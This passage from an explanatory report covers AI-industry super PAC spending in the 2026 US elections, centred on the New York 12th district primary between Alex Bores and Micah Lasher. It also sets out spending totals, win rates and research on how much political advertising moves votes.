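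The nonprofit seems to have paid for that advertisement itself rather than through one of its super PACs. If the ad counted as election work, the nonprofit had to pay for it with other donors' money under the terms Anthropic described in July.

Donalds gave both sides reason for hope. In private conversations and questionnaires, he had endorsed a light federal standard, which Leading the Future wants. He had also said states need to protect children from AI, as Public First argues. His campaign said he "answers to no one but the people of Florida."

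The two networks can't both get the preemption policy they want, so their spending makes more sense as a way to buy access. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, said they disagree on AI policy "but they agree money gets you in the room." AnthroPAC's gifts seem to have had a similar purpose, but each network spent at least 800 times AnthroPAC's average gift on one candidate.

Leading the Future's and Public First Action's spending on Donalds may have largely canceled out. He got more than $4 million of advertising and didn't have to choose between them. If only Leading the Future had helped him, it would have been the one network he owed when an AI bill reached his desk. Public First Action's matching support reduced that advantage and left both networks closer to where they would have been if neither had spent anything. But neither could safely stop alone, because the other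 would then be his only backer in the industry.

He also had larger supporters. The investor Jeff Yass gave him $7.5 million, mainly because of a shared interest in school choice, according to *The billionaire trying to reinvent Florida schools has a $7.5 million bet* (Yee, 2026). Leading the Future had promised less, and with Trump's endorsement and a long lead in the polls, he didn't depend on any one donor.

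### Tennessee and the state legislatures

Public First's choice in Tennessee was more clearly connected to policy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, had defended state AI laws in Congress. Public First endorsed her and spent at least $100,000 but less than $1 million on an issue advertisement, according to the anonymous tracker. She won the Republican nomination in August, and *Sen. Marsha Blackburn wins GOP nomination for Tennessee governor* (Parks, 2026) reported that she was expected to win the general election easily.

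AI money probably had little to do with Blackburn's primary victory. A PAC linked to the Club for Growth, a conservative group, raised $4.6 million between April and June and ran advertisements for her, according to News From The States. One showed Trump praising her, and another attacked her rival John Rose as too soft on China. Supporting Blackburn had a drawback for defenders of state AI laws. She could sign such laws as governor, but she would have to leave the Senate, where she had already stopped Congress from blocking them.

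Leading the Future also supported candidates for state legislatures. In May it endorsed 16 sitting legislators in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. All 16 were Republicans, although the network supports both parties in Congress. Republicans controlled both legislative chambers in all of those states except Michigan and Pennsylvania. Like Meta, the network mostly sought allies in the party that could pass or block bills.

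Nobody outside the network knows how much it spent on this help. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, ran "paid awareness campaigns," advertisements that promote a legislator's work without asking for a vote. The tracker found no disclosed amounts for any of the 16. An opponent in Arizona who saw the advertisements couldn't look up what they cost or who paid for them.

The same problem affects the nonprofit's data center campaign, which Axios reported would pay for advertising, local organizing and research. The campaign began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, which all elected governors in November. Data centers were a major issue in the midterms, so the campaign could have influenced voters without naming a candidate.

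AI groups spent at least $7 million in state races, according to public records and news reports. Meta's committees spent about $3.3 million, and the two rival networks spent more than $4 million in Florida. The total excludes the nonprofits' issue ads and any other spending by Meta's committees that appears only in individual states' files.

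## What happened in New York's 12th district?

In Florida the two networks supported the same man, and in most other places they avoided each other's races. They opposed each other directly only once, in the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Jerry Nadler, who had been in the House since the early 1990s, was retiring. Democrats in the district outnumber Republicans by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the primary would in effect choose the next member of Congress.

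### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, 35, represents part of the Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly. He used to be a data scientist at Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, and says he quit over its work for immigration enforcement. He led the effort to pass the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It makes major AI companies report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

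The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The final law has no such ban, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

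Leading the Future opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker one, but it kept campaigning against Bores, whose views it called extreme. Bores says the group's donors pledged $10 million to stop him.

This made little sense as a way to win a vote in Congress, because Bores's main rival, Assembly member Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and nobody hostile to AI regulation was likely to win such a liberal district. It fits the group's strategy of deterrence better. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Public First was also signaling to legislators that it would support those who led a push for AI regulation. Bores similarly argued, in an article listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), that every other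 politician would learn from what happened to him.

### From the first attack to the last week

Bores expected the attacks to avoid AI because polls showed broad support for safety rules. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI." But the first advertisement, a 42-second spot, was about the RAISE Act. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, called his legislation "ideological," according to Common Dreams.

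Other advertisements attacked Bores over Palantir, accusing him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for deportations. That subject was far more likely to anger Manhattan Democrats than a state reporting rule. The charge was odd coming from this network, because one of its donors was a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

By February 19, the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores. That day, Bloomberg Government reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was spending $450,000 to support him. In early March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported $1.95 million in spending against him and $602,208 for him.

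Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* shows that by June 4, Bores's supporters had overtaken Think Big in spending, $5.50 million to $4.17 million. Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.01 million of the $5.50 million, and a super PAC called You Can Push Back had spent $1.90 million. The remaining $581,549 came from Dream NYC, which existed only to support Bores. Transformer's *Dream NYC* shows that an Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, had given $290,000 of the $402,510 the group raised by the end of March. OpenAI's employees had given $57,500 to Bores's own campaign, although the company's president was helping to pay for the advertisements against him.

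Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates," though the threats came from Leading the Future.

Bores's rivals used the help against him. At a televised debate on June 4, Lasher said Bores was telling voters only "half the story," leaving out what Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending to elect him. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, called Bores's proposed AI regulation "a dream come true" for tech companies. Anthropic says its own gifts couldn't be used in elections, but few viewers were likely to know that. Leading the Future had said from the start that Anthropic and its investors would try to buy the seat for Bores.

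*A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) described a commercial break in the debate in which three of the five advertisements were about Bores. Think Big's ad accused him of being "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him. One used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores," and the other presented him as a champion of working people.

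Jobs and Democracy did most of its spending after that debate. Its total for Bores rose from $3.01 million to $15.03 million, about four times what his own campaign had raised by June 3. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists more than $3.6 million from June 15 to June 18 for television, digital and newspaper ads, digital billboards and a billboard truck. Think Big's spending against him roughly doubled after June 4, to $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

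### Why do the published totals differ?

Published figures for AI groups' spending on this race differ. On election night, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million. Three days later, Fortune put spending on Bores's side at $19 million.

| Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Source | Whose support for Bores it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
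| February 19 | $450,000 | $1.1 million | Bloomberg Government | Jobs and Democracy |
| Early March | $602,208 | $1.95 million | Transformer | Public First network |
| June 4 | $5.50 million | $4.17 million | Transformer | Three super PACs |
| June 17 | More than $10 million | $7.6 million | Brown and colleagues | Groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| June 23 | $13 million | $8 million | NOTUS | Public First network |
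| June 26 | $19 million | $8 million | Rogelberg | All super PACs favoring AI safety rules |
| December 1 | $15.03 million | $8.16 million | Transformer | Jobs and Democracy |

Most of the growth is real spending, because the campaign sped up toward the end. The $15 million figure is lower than the $19 million one because it counts fewer groups. The $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy, Larsen's $3.5 million and Dream NYC's $581,549 add up to $19.1 million, almost exactly Fortune's figure.

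It's harder to explain why Sledge found only $21.3 million from the two networks when Transformer's figures add up to $23.2 million. Duplicate filings are one possibility. Citation Needed's list has six digital purchases of exactly $294,142 and five of exactly $114,285, all between June 15 and 17. If each set were a single purchase reported several times, the total would fall by about $1.9 million, roughly the size of the gap. But they could also be separate purchases of the same size. Jobs and Democracy reported paying out $20.07 million by the end of September, enough to cover every entry. Transformer's *About This Tracker* also says the tracker replaces a filing when a committee amends it, which should remove many duplicates.

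### Lasher wins

Lasher won with 41,940 votes, or 38.9 percent. Bores got 37,637, or 34.9 percent. Schlossberg was third with 10.9 percent, followed by the scientist Nina Schwalbe with 7.2 percent and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, with 6.1 percent. Lasher then won the seat in November.

AI policy had given voters little reason to choose between the top two candidates. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he couldn't.

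Lasher had other advantages. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*. Hochul also supported him, as did former mayor Michael Bloomberg, another of his old bosses. Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Lasher's Assembly district is on the Upper West Side, Nadler's base for decades. He won there comfortably and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, where Bores should have been strongest.

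Bores had institutional support of his own, including from the state AFL-CIO and the city's main teachers' union. But he lacked Nadler's endorsement, which probably mattered a lot in a district where many people had been voting for Nadler for 30 years.

### Did the AI money change the result?

The polls give some evidence of what happened, though their sponsors often had a stake in the race. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) covered 404 likely voters in March, and the firm polled again in May. Emerson College Polling surveyed the district for the television station that held the June 4 debate. AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, polled only Democrats aged 50 and over. All figures in the table are percentages.

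| Dates | Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
| February 26–27 | Poll released by Public First | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| March 9–13 | Hart | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| May 6–9 | Hart | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| May 16–17 | Emerson | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
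| May 27–June 1 | AARP (aged 50 and over) | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 |
| June 23 | Result | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

The simplest reading is that the attacks worked. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, and he lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of the people who voted, had chosen him instead. Months of hostile advertising could plausibly have moved that many.

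The Hart survey gives this reading a little support. In March, 17 percent of voters had a negative view of Bores, compared with 6 percent for Lasher, and more people had recently heard mostly bad things about Bores than mostly good things. But Schlossberg and Conway had even higher negative ratings without a super PAC spending millions against them. After about $2 million of attacks, more than half of voters had heard nothing recent about Bores. Among those who knew all four leading candidates, Bores led Lasher by 38 percent to 24 percent. That group included at most about 170 people, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but it doesn't look like the attacks had succeeded.

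The attacks didn't visibly lower Bores's support either. He was at about 20 percent in most polls from late February to early June, while Think Big's spending more than doubled. But the attacks may have kept him from rising during those months.

Bores's allies concluded the opposite, that the attacks made him a serious contender. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Izaguirre also thought the spending seemed to have elevated Bores by letting him run as the man the AI industry feared. Bores said the attack ads were helping his name recognition, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*.

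Leading the Future's attacks probably did help Bores get noticed in a field that included a Kennedy, Jack Schlossberg. Public First's network also probably wouldn't have spent $15 million on Bores if Leading the Future had ignored him. But Calvin's comparison leaves out Lasher, who was at 8 percent in the same early February poll that had Bores at 9, and who rose even further without any AI group attacking him. Both men were state legislators whom many voters didn't know in February, and both gained as Schlossberg faded and people began to pay attention. Most of Bores's rise could have happened for the same reasons, without a backlash.

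The fight made AI a subject of the debates and the news coverage, but it is harder to tell whether it also made AI an issue for voters. AARP asked older Democrats which of 11 issues mattered most to their vote, and 49 percent chose threats to democracy. AI wasn't one of the choices, so the poll doesn't measure how many would have picked it.

A third reading is that the AI money canceled out and Lasher won for ordinary reasons. Rogelberg noted that Lasher had been expected to beat Bores. He already had a large lead in prediction markets in early March, when AI groups had spent only about $2.6 million on the race. Bores didn't close the gap even though Jobs and Democracy spent about $12 million supporting him after June 4, three times what Think Big spent against him in the same period. From the Emerson poll in mid-May to the vote, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17.

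Bloomberg's money may help explain why. His $10 million for Lasher, plus the $8.2 million Leading the Future spent against Bores, came to $18.2 million, close to the $19 million that groups spent supporting Bores. The two candidates also drew different voters. Lasher led by 11 points among Democrats aged 50 and over in AARP's poll, and that age group made up about 62 percent of Hart's sample of likely voters. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district.

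This third reading fits the evidence best, as long as it refers to the net effect. Each side's spending might have moved several thousand votes, in opposite directions. If Leading the Future had spent nothing, Bores might have won over 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or he might have received $15 million less in support and finished further behind. The margin was four points, so "AI money decided nothing" is too strong a claim.

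The AI money may also have pushed some candidates out of the race. Several, including city council member Erik Bottcher and nonprofit executive Liam Elkind, left early as the race became more expensive. Bottcher and Elkind later endorsed Lasher. The general cost of a Manhattan campaign may have been enough to make them leave, but if the AI spending sped up their exit, it helped Lasher in a way that polls of the remaining candidates would not show.

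A better test would compare voters who got the advertising with voters who didn't. This isn't possible with television, because the whole district gets the same channels. But a group that sends mailers or text messages can leave out some apartment buildings at random, then compare precinct results or survey people in both sets of buildings. Bores should have done better where the messages weren't sent if the attacks worked, and worse if they backfired. Similar results would suggest that this part of the campaign did little. To test whether the attacks made Bores famous, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after the first advertisement and see whether recognition of him grew faster than recognition of Lasher.

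### What they said afterwards

"I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," Bores told supporters on election night, according to NOTUS. He said some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make him an example.

NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first wins in a competitive election, but the group didn't celebrate it. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, the group's co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible for the defeat. The group may also have seen little to gain from boasting, since the winner had co-sponsored the same law and had just rejected both AI companies in his victory speech.

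Six days before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First prepared for a loss by telling the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." He had a point on policy, but his network could have had Lasher's vote in Congress without spending anything. It had spent about $400 for every vote Bores received, and Kovacevich thought it had wanted to be able to say that it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion."

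## How much was spent in all, and did it win elections?

Leading the Future's super PACs spent $37.6 million and the Public First network's spent $26.4 million, for a total of $64 million. The two networks spent $23.2 million on the fight over Bores, more than a third of their spending on federal races. The lowest published total for AI money in the 2026 elections is a little above $64 million, and the amounts the groups have announced add up to more than $300 million.

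### Why do the totals differ so much?

The lowest and best documented of these totals is the $79 million that AI super PACs spent across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The number comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by Molly White, who writes the Citation Needed newsletter, and covers independent expenditures in federal races. The two large networks spent about $64 million of it. Smaller groups, including Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, the Guardrails Alliance, and the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future, spent the other $15 million or so.

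Independent expenditures are only part of a super PAC's spending, which also covers things like staff, polling and research. Think Big had paid out $23.09 million by October 14, according to Transformer, but had reported only $18.79 million in independent expenditures by December 1.

Fundraising totals are higher still. The two networks' federal super PACs took in about $106 million from outside donors, excluding transfers between committees. The groups' own announcements give higher totals because they include nonprofits. Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million in April. Public First Action's June figure plus Anthropic's July gift comes to about $100 million, and Meta set aside $65 million for state races. These amounts add up to about $305 million.

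Meta took back at least $25 million of the $305 million. Another $25 million was probably the Brockmans' second gift, which they never made. That leaves about $255 million, and nobody outside the groups knows how much of it went to elections, how much paid for lobbying and issue campaigns, and how much is unspent.

Spending totals also depend on when they were counted. In June, an NPR report carried by KERA News (2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $23.5 million, using a count by the research group OpenSecrets. That was correct at the time but is $14 million below the current figure.

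Many reports also combine AI spending with cryptocurrency spending. White's *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* said the two industries had "spent more than $400 million this cycle." After the election, White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) put their super PACs' spending at $250 million. The earlier number probably includes money that companies had given to political groups but the groups hadn't spent. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that crypto committees alone had about $260 million and spent a little over $170 million of it. Subtracting that $170 million from the $250 million total leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches Stan's figure.

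| What the figure counts | Amount | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates | $198,250 | Probably mid-October | Transformer |
| Public First network, independent expenditures | $26.4 million | December 1 | Transformer |
| Leading the Future network, independent expenditures | $37.6 million | Early December | Citation Needed |
| All AI super PACs, federal independent expenditures | $79 million | November 5 | Stan |
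| Crypto PACs, spending | Over $170 million | November 4 | Grigera Naón |
| Crypto and AI super PACs, spending | $250 million | November 13 | White |
| Meta's state committees, budget after refunds | Up to $40 million | August | Anastasakos |
| Public First Action, claimed fundraising plus Anthropic's second gift | About $100 million | July | Axios; Anthropic |
| Leading the Future, claimed fundraising including its nonprofit | Over $140 million | April | Axios |

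For every dollar AnthroPAC gave a candidate, AI super PACs spent about $400.

Elon Musk's donations are hard to classify in a table like this. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* refers to "hundreds of millions of dollars" from technology companies and their executives. Whether the industry's total is that large depends on whether a gift meant simply to elect Republicans counts as industry money when it comes from someone like Musk, who has an AI business among several others.

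No count is complete. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) calls the full amount of corporate spending unknown and "certainly higher" than the reported sums. The $64 million is still the most useful figure for examining who won, because the filings tie each part of it to a candidate.

### Who won the primaries?

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count in late October. That is nearly four-fifths of their spending on federal races.

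Leading the Future started well. Its super PAC American Mission spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans who won their House primaries on March 3. It also spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st district by about five points.

These victories are weak evidence that the money worked. Trump had endorsed both Texans, and both won more than half the vote, which Texas requires to avoid a runoff. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded from these outright wins that the races "were never close." That goes slightly too far, since advertising could have lifted a candidate from 48 percent to 51 and spared her a runoff. But neither candidate seems likely to have lost the nomination without help.

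Leading the Future suffered its first defeat in Illinois, which voted on March 17. Think Big spent $1.14 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won the Democratic nomination in the 8th district, and $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd. Jackson, a former congressman who pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013, lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner.

The networks probably fought each other in only one race. Fortune (2026) reported that Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million attacking Jackson, which would make it two. But Transformer's list of that committee's spending, which comes from FEC filings, includes nothing against Jackson, so another group more likely paid for the attacks.

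By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and one, Jackson, had lost. Bores, the only candidate the network opposed, had also lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Carson said at that point that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November, but its super PACs spent on 16 candidates. His figure may have included races where the nonprofit would run issue advertisements. If it didn't, the network did far less than it had planned.

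### What happened in November?

Leading the Future also held back. It had $31 million ready in mid-July, according to the headline of Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but Stan, citing WIRED, noted that it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge compared the networks' filings with independent race ratings and found that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Late spending probably raised that share a little.

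Sledge thinks the groups stepped back because they saw how unpopular AI had become. The unspent money is better evidence of a retreat than the spending on safe seats, because Leading the Future had always planned to support some safe incumbents, as Fairshake does. A group that finishes a fight for control of Congress with a large balance has either decided its advertisements wouldn't help or decided to save the money for later.

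South Carolina was the big exception. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline." American Mission first spent $374,286 on Lindsey Graham, then switched to Darline Graham for the primary runoff, according to Citation Needed. The network's data center committee, Building the Future, added $2.51 million in the last weeks.

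Reports of the total spent supporting Darline Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the vote, gave the lowest figure. Stan gave $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed's tracker now lists $5.2 million. The increases probably reflect late filings. Each figure includes support in the runoff as well as the general election.

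Buckhout lost as well, and Democrat Don Davis kept his seat. The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that some OpenAI employees had promised to help fund, spent $612,000 opposing her. Davis had received $1,250 from AnthroPAC.

Public First's results were better, though it had less at stake:

| Race | What the network spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 8th district | $599,445 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Democrat Manny Rutinel |
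| Nebraska Senate | $262,625 for Republican Pete Ricketts, in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $959,908 for Republican Rhett Marques, in his primary | Marques lost to Democrat Shomari Figures |

In Colorado, Larsen's super PAC had also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win his primary, and Anthropic employees had given directly to his campaign. In Alabama, Figures won even though his district's new lines favored Republicans. The network also spent $570,204 on Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running against Republican congressman Max Miller in Ohio. The counts below leave out the Ohio race because it isn't on White's list of competitive races.

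Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans in four of the Senate races on White's list, and all four lost. It spent about $2.1 million in total on Mike Rogers in Michigan, Susan Collins in Maine, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas.

In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either side of the AI industry lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cited. But Republicans of every kind did very badly in 2026, so these losses don't show that AI money hurt them. In *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, Friedman (2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993.

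A fairer test compares those candidates with Republicans in similar races who had no help from AI or crypto super PACs. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists Zach Nunn in Iowa, Mike Lawler in New York and Michael Whatley in North Carolina as having no such spending in their races. All three lost. Three candidates are too few for a proper comparison, and Whatley was already behind in the ratings, but their defeats suggest that Republicans could lose in 2026 even without AI money in their races.

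AnthroPAC's donations look safer because they went to people who were likely to stay in office. At least three of its recipients lost: Nunn, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Jon Husted in Ohio. Together they had received $8,500, about 4 percent of what AnthroPAC gave to candidates. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Senate candidate, also lost, but it is unclear whether he was the Rogers AnthroPAC supported.

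### Why do win rates mislead?

A political group can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. White's analysis of Fairshake shows how much this affects the rate.

Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that its side had won 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. That is 84 of 92 in total, or 91 percent, close to Fairshake's own count.

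But 80 percent of the races in that count had a predictable winner. Fairshake's side won 56 percent of the other 18 races, and someone picking sides by coin flip would do at least that well about 41 percent of the time. The group could also have raised its overall win rate to 94 percent, without changing any result, by sending small sums to another 50 certain winners.

Another flaw in counting races is that a $50,000 race counts as much as a $50 million one. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake won more than nine in ten of its races, but about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

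The same breakdown is less complete for the AI networks. Their figures in the table use their primary records as of early July and the competitive general elections that White listed as decided on November 4. The table credits Leading the Future with Bores's defeat. The last row counts only known losses, so the true shares for the AI networks could be higher.

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First network |
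|---|---|---|---|
| Overall record | 84 of 92 races | 26 of 27 primaries | 10 of 11 primaries |
| Competitive general elections | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Share of money on the losing side | About half | At least 19 percent | At least 60 percent |

Both AI networks won more than nine in ten of their primaries. Public First did better in November, but most of its money went to Bores, who lost. Leading the Future lost both of its competitive general elections, though most of its money went to races where its side won or is not known to have lost.

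Leading the Future's record also depends heavily on the campaign against Bores, which took 22 percent of its spending. His defeat counts as a success even if Lasher would have won anyway, in which case the money made no more difference than the network's spending on safe seats.

White's combined numbers can also be misleading about the AI groups. As of November 4, crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called so far, spending $74.7 million on that side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, and about $8 million came from the AI groups.

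The set of competitive races also changes during a campaign. White's tracker uses ratings from the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, as of October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House, after much of the AI money had been spent. When Leading the Future announced earlier in the year that it would support Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district, Fox News described the district as "reliably Republican." The day after the election, the race was too close to call. A donor who thought Flint was safe in the spring would seem by autumn to have backed a candidate who might lose.

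### Can advertising change how people vote?

Since the results alone can't show what the money did, it helps to know what political advertising usually does.

The average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices in a general election is close to zero. Kalla and Broockman reached that conclusion in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mails, calls or visits a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters the campaign didn't contact. Contact months before the election sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had usually faded by the time they voted.

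The main exceptions were primaries and ballot measures, where campaigns did persuade some people. Voters in a general election can go by the party label, but candidates in a primary all have the same one, so mailers and advertisements are more useful to voters there. Kalla and Broockman had fewer experiments on primaries and ballot measures to draw on, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

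Those experiments mostly tested mail, phone calls and visits, while super PACs spend a lot on television. To study television, researchers usually compare neighboring counties that have similar residents but get their broadcasts from different cities. One county may see many more of a candidate's advertisements because of an unrelated contest across the border.

Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti did this for three presidential elections in *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018). A large increase of one standard deviation in a party's advertising advantage improved its margin by about half a percentage point. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw used a similar method for races from president down to state offices in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). The effects were much larger in the lower-level races, where voters know less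 about the candidates.

Individual advertisements change few votes, even when people have to watch them. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. An advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average. But both candidates were already very well known, and advertisements could help a newcomer to politics more.

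Any support gained from advertising may not last. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to choose at random where and when some of its television ads would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that heavy advertising raised Perry's support by several points, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

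By these findings, the AI groups were right to spend mainly in primaries. Advertising was most likely to help little-known candidates in open races when it ran close to the vote. Buckhout's primary fits that description best. She won by about five points, so if the race came down to her and one rival, the ads would have needed to win over about 2.5 percent of voters to change the result. That is possible for a $509,000 ad campaign in a House primary. It's much less likely that $1 million changed the result for Ritchie Torres or Joseph Morelle, both incumbent New York Democrats.

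Graham's race was close to the worst case for campaign spending to make a difference. Most South Carolina voters were choosing between parties, in a year when voters nationwide had turned against Republicans. A few million dollars more might have shifted the vote by about a point.

Crypto's results fit the same pattern. According to White, 64 percent of the money that crypto groups spent on competitive primaries and runoffs went to winners, while Fairshake won only one of its four competitive general elections. But the groups may also have picked their primary candidates more carefully, and most of the losses from the Democratic wave came in November.

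None of these studies measures deterrence, such as a candidate deciding not to run or a member of Congress dropping a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

### How the networks judged their results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to Stan. The South Carolina result supports that claim, since Leading the Future lost the general election race it spent the most on there. The claim is weaker for the election as a whole, because voters were replacing Republicans across the country, including one whom Public First had spent nearly $1 million on. Public First had also lost the race it spent the most on, in June.

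The setback also left intact much of what Leading the Future had paid for. AI and crypto super PACs "went undefeated in races they were always going to win," in White's words, and Leading the Future backed candidates in many of those races. It spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats, mostly in safe seats, and their party is about to control both chambers. Those members may not feel they owe the network much, but it will at least have contacts in the new majority.

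Leading the Future argued for its own influence mostly during the primaries, citing a "string of primary wins" when it told Fox News about its next round of spending. Its record was nearly perfect by July, but the wins are weak evidence of its influence because so many of the winners were incumbents or had Trump's endorsement.

Some people close to the network were less convinced that the spending worked. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the groups pushing for faster AI development.

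Neither network has published polls from before and after its advertisements ran, or any other evidence that would show whether its spending won elections. Both probably have such polls, because a super PAC that spends $500,000 on a House primary normally surveys the district first, at least to decide what to put in the advertisements.

### How much is left?

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. Its federal committees had raised about $76 million. They spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures and sent $3 million to the Florida committee, which leaves roughly $15 million for consultants, research, gifts to the network's nonprofit and other costs.

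Public First's three super PACs had much less, about $1.8 million between them on September 30, according to figures from Transformer. But the nonprofit, whose balance is secret, can send them more at any time. AnthroPAC had $82,268 on October 14.

Crypto's committees have the most left, around $90 million if they had as much to spend as Grigera Naón reported. Super PACs don't have to return unspent money, so all of these groups can spend it in the 2028 campaign. Leading the Future will start with about a fifth of the $100 million it promised at its launch.

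## Why did so few of the advertisements mention AI, and what did voters think?

Most ads from AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI, The Texas Tribune reported in April. The day before the election, an analysis by Koltai for the investigative group Bellingcat found that ads from both networks often left AI out. The analysis covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns.

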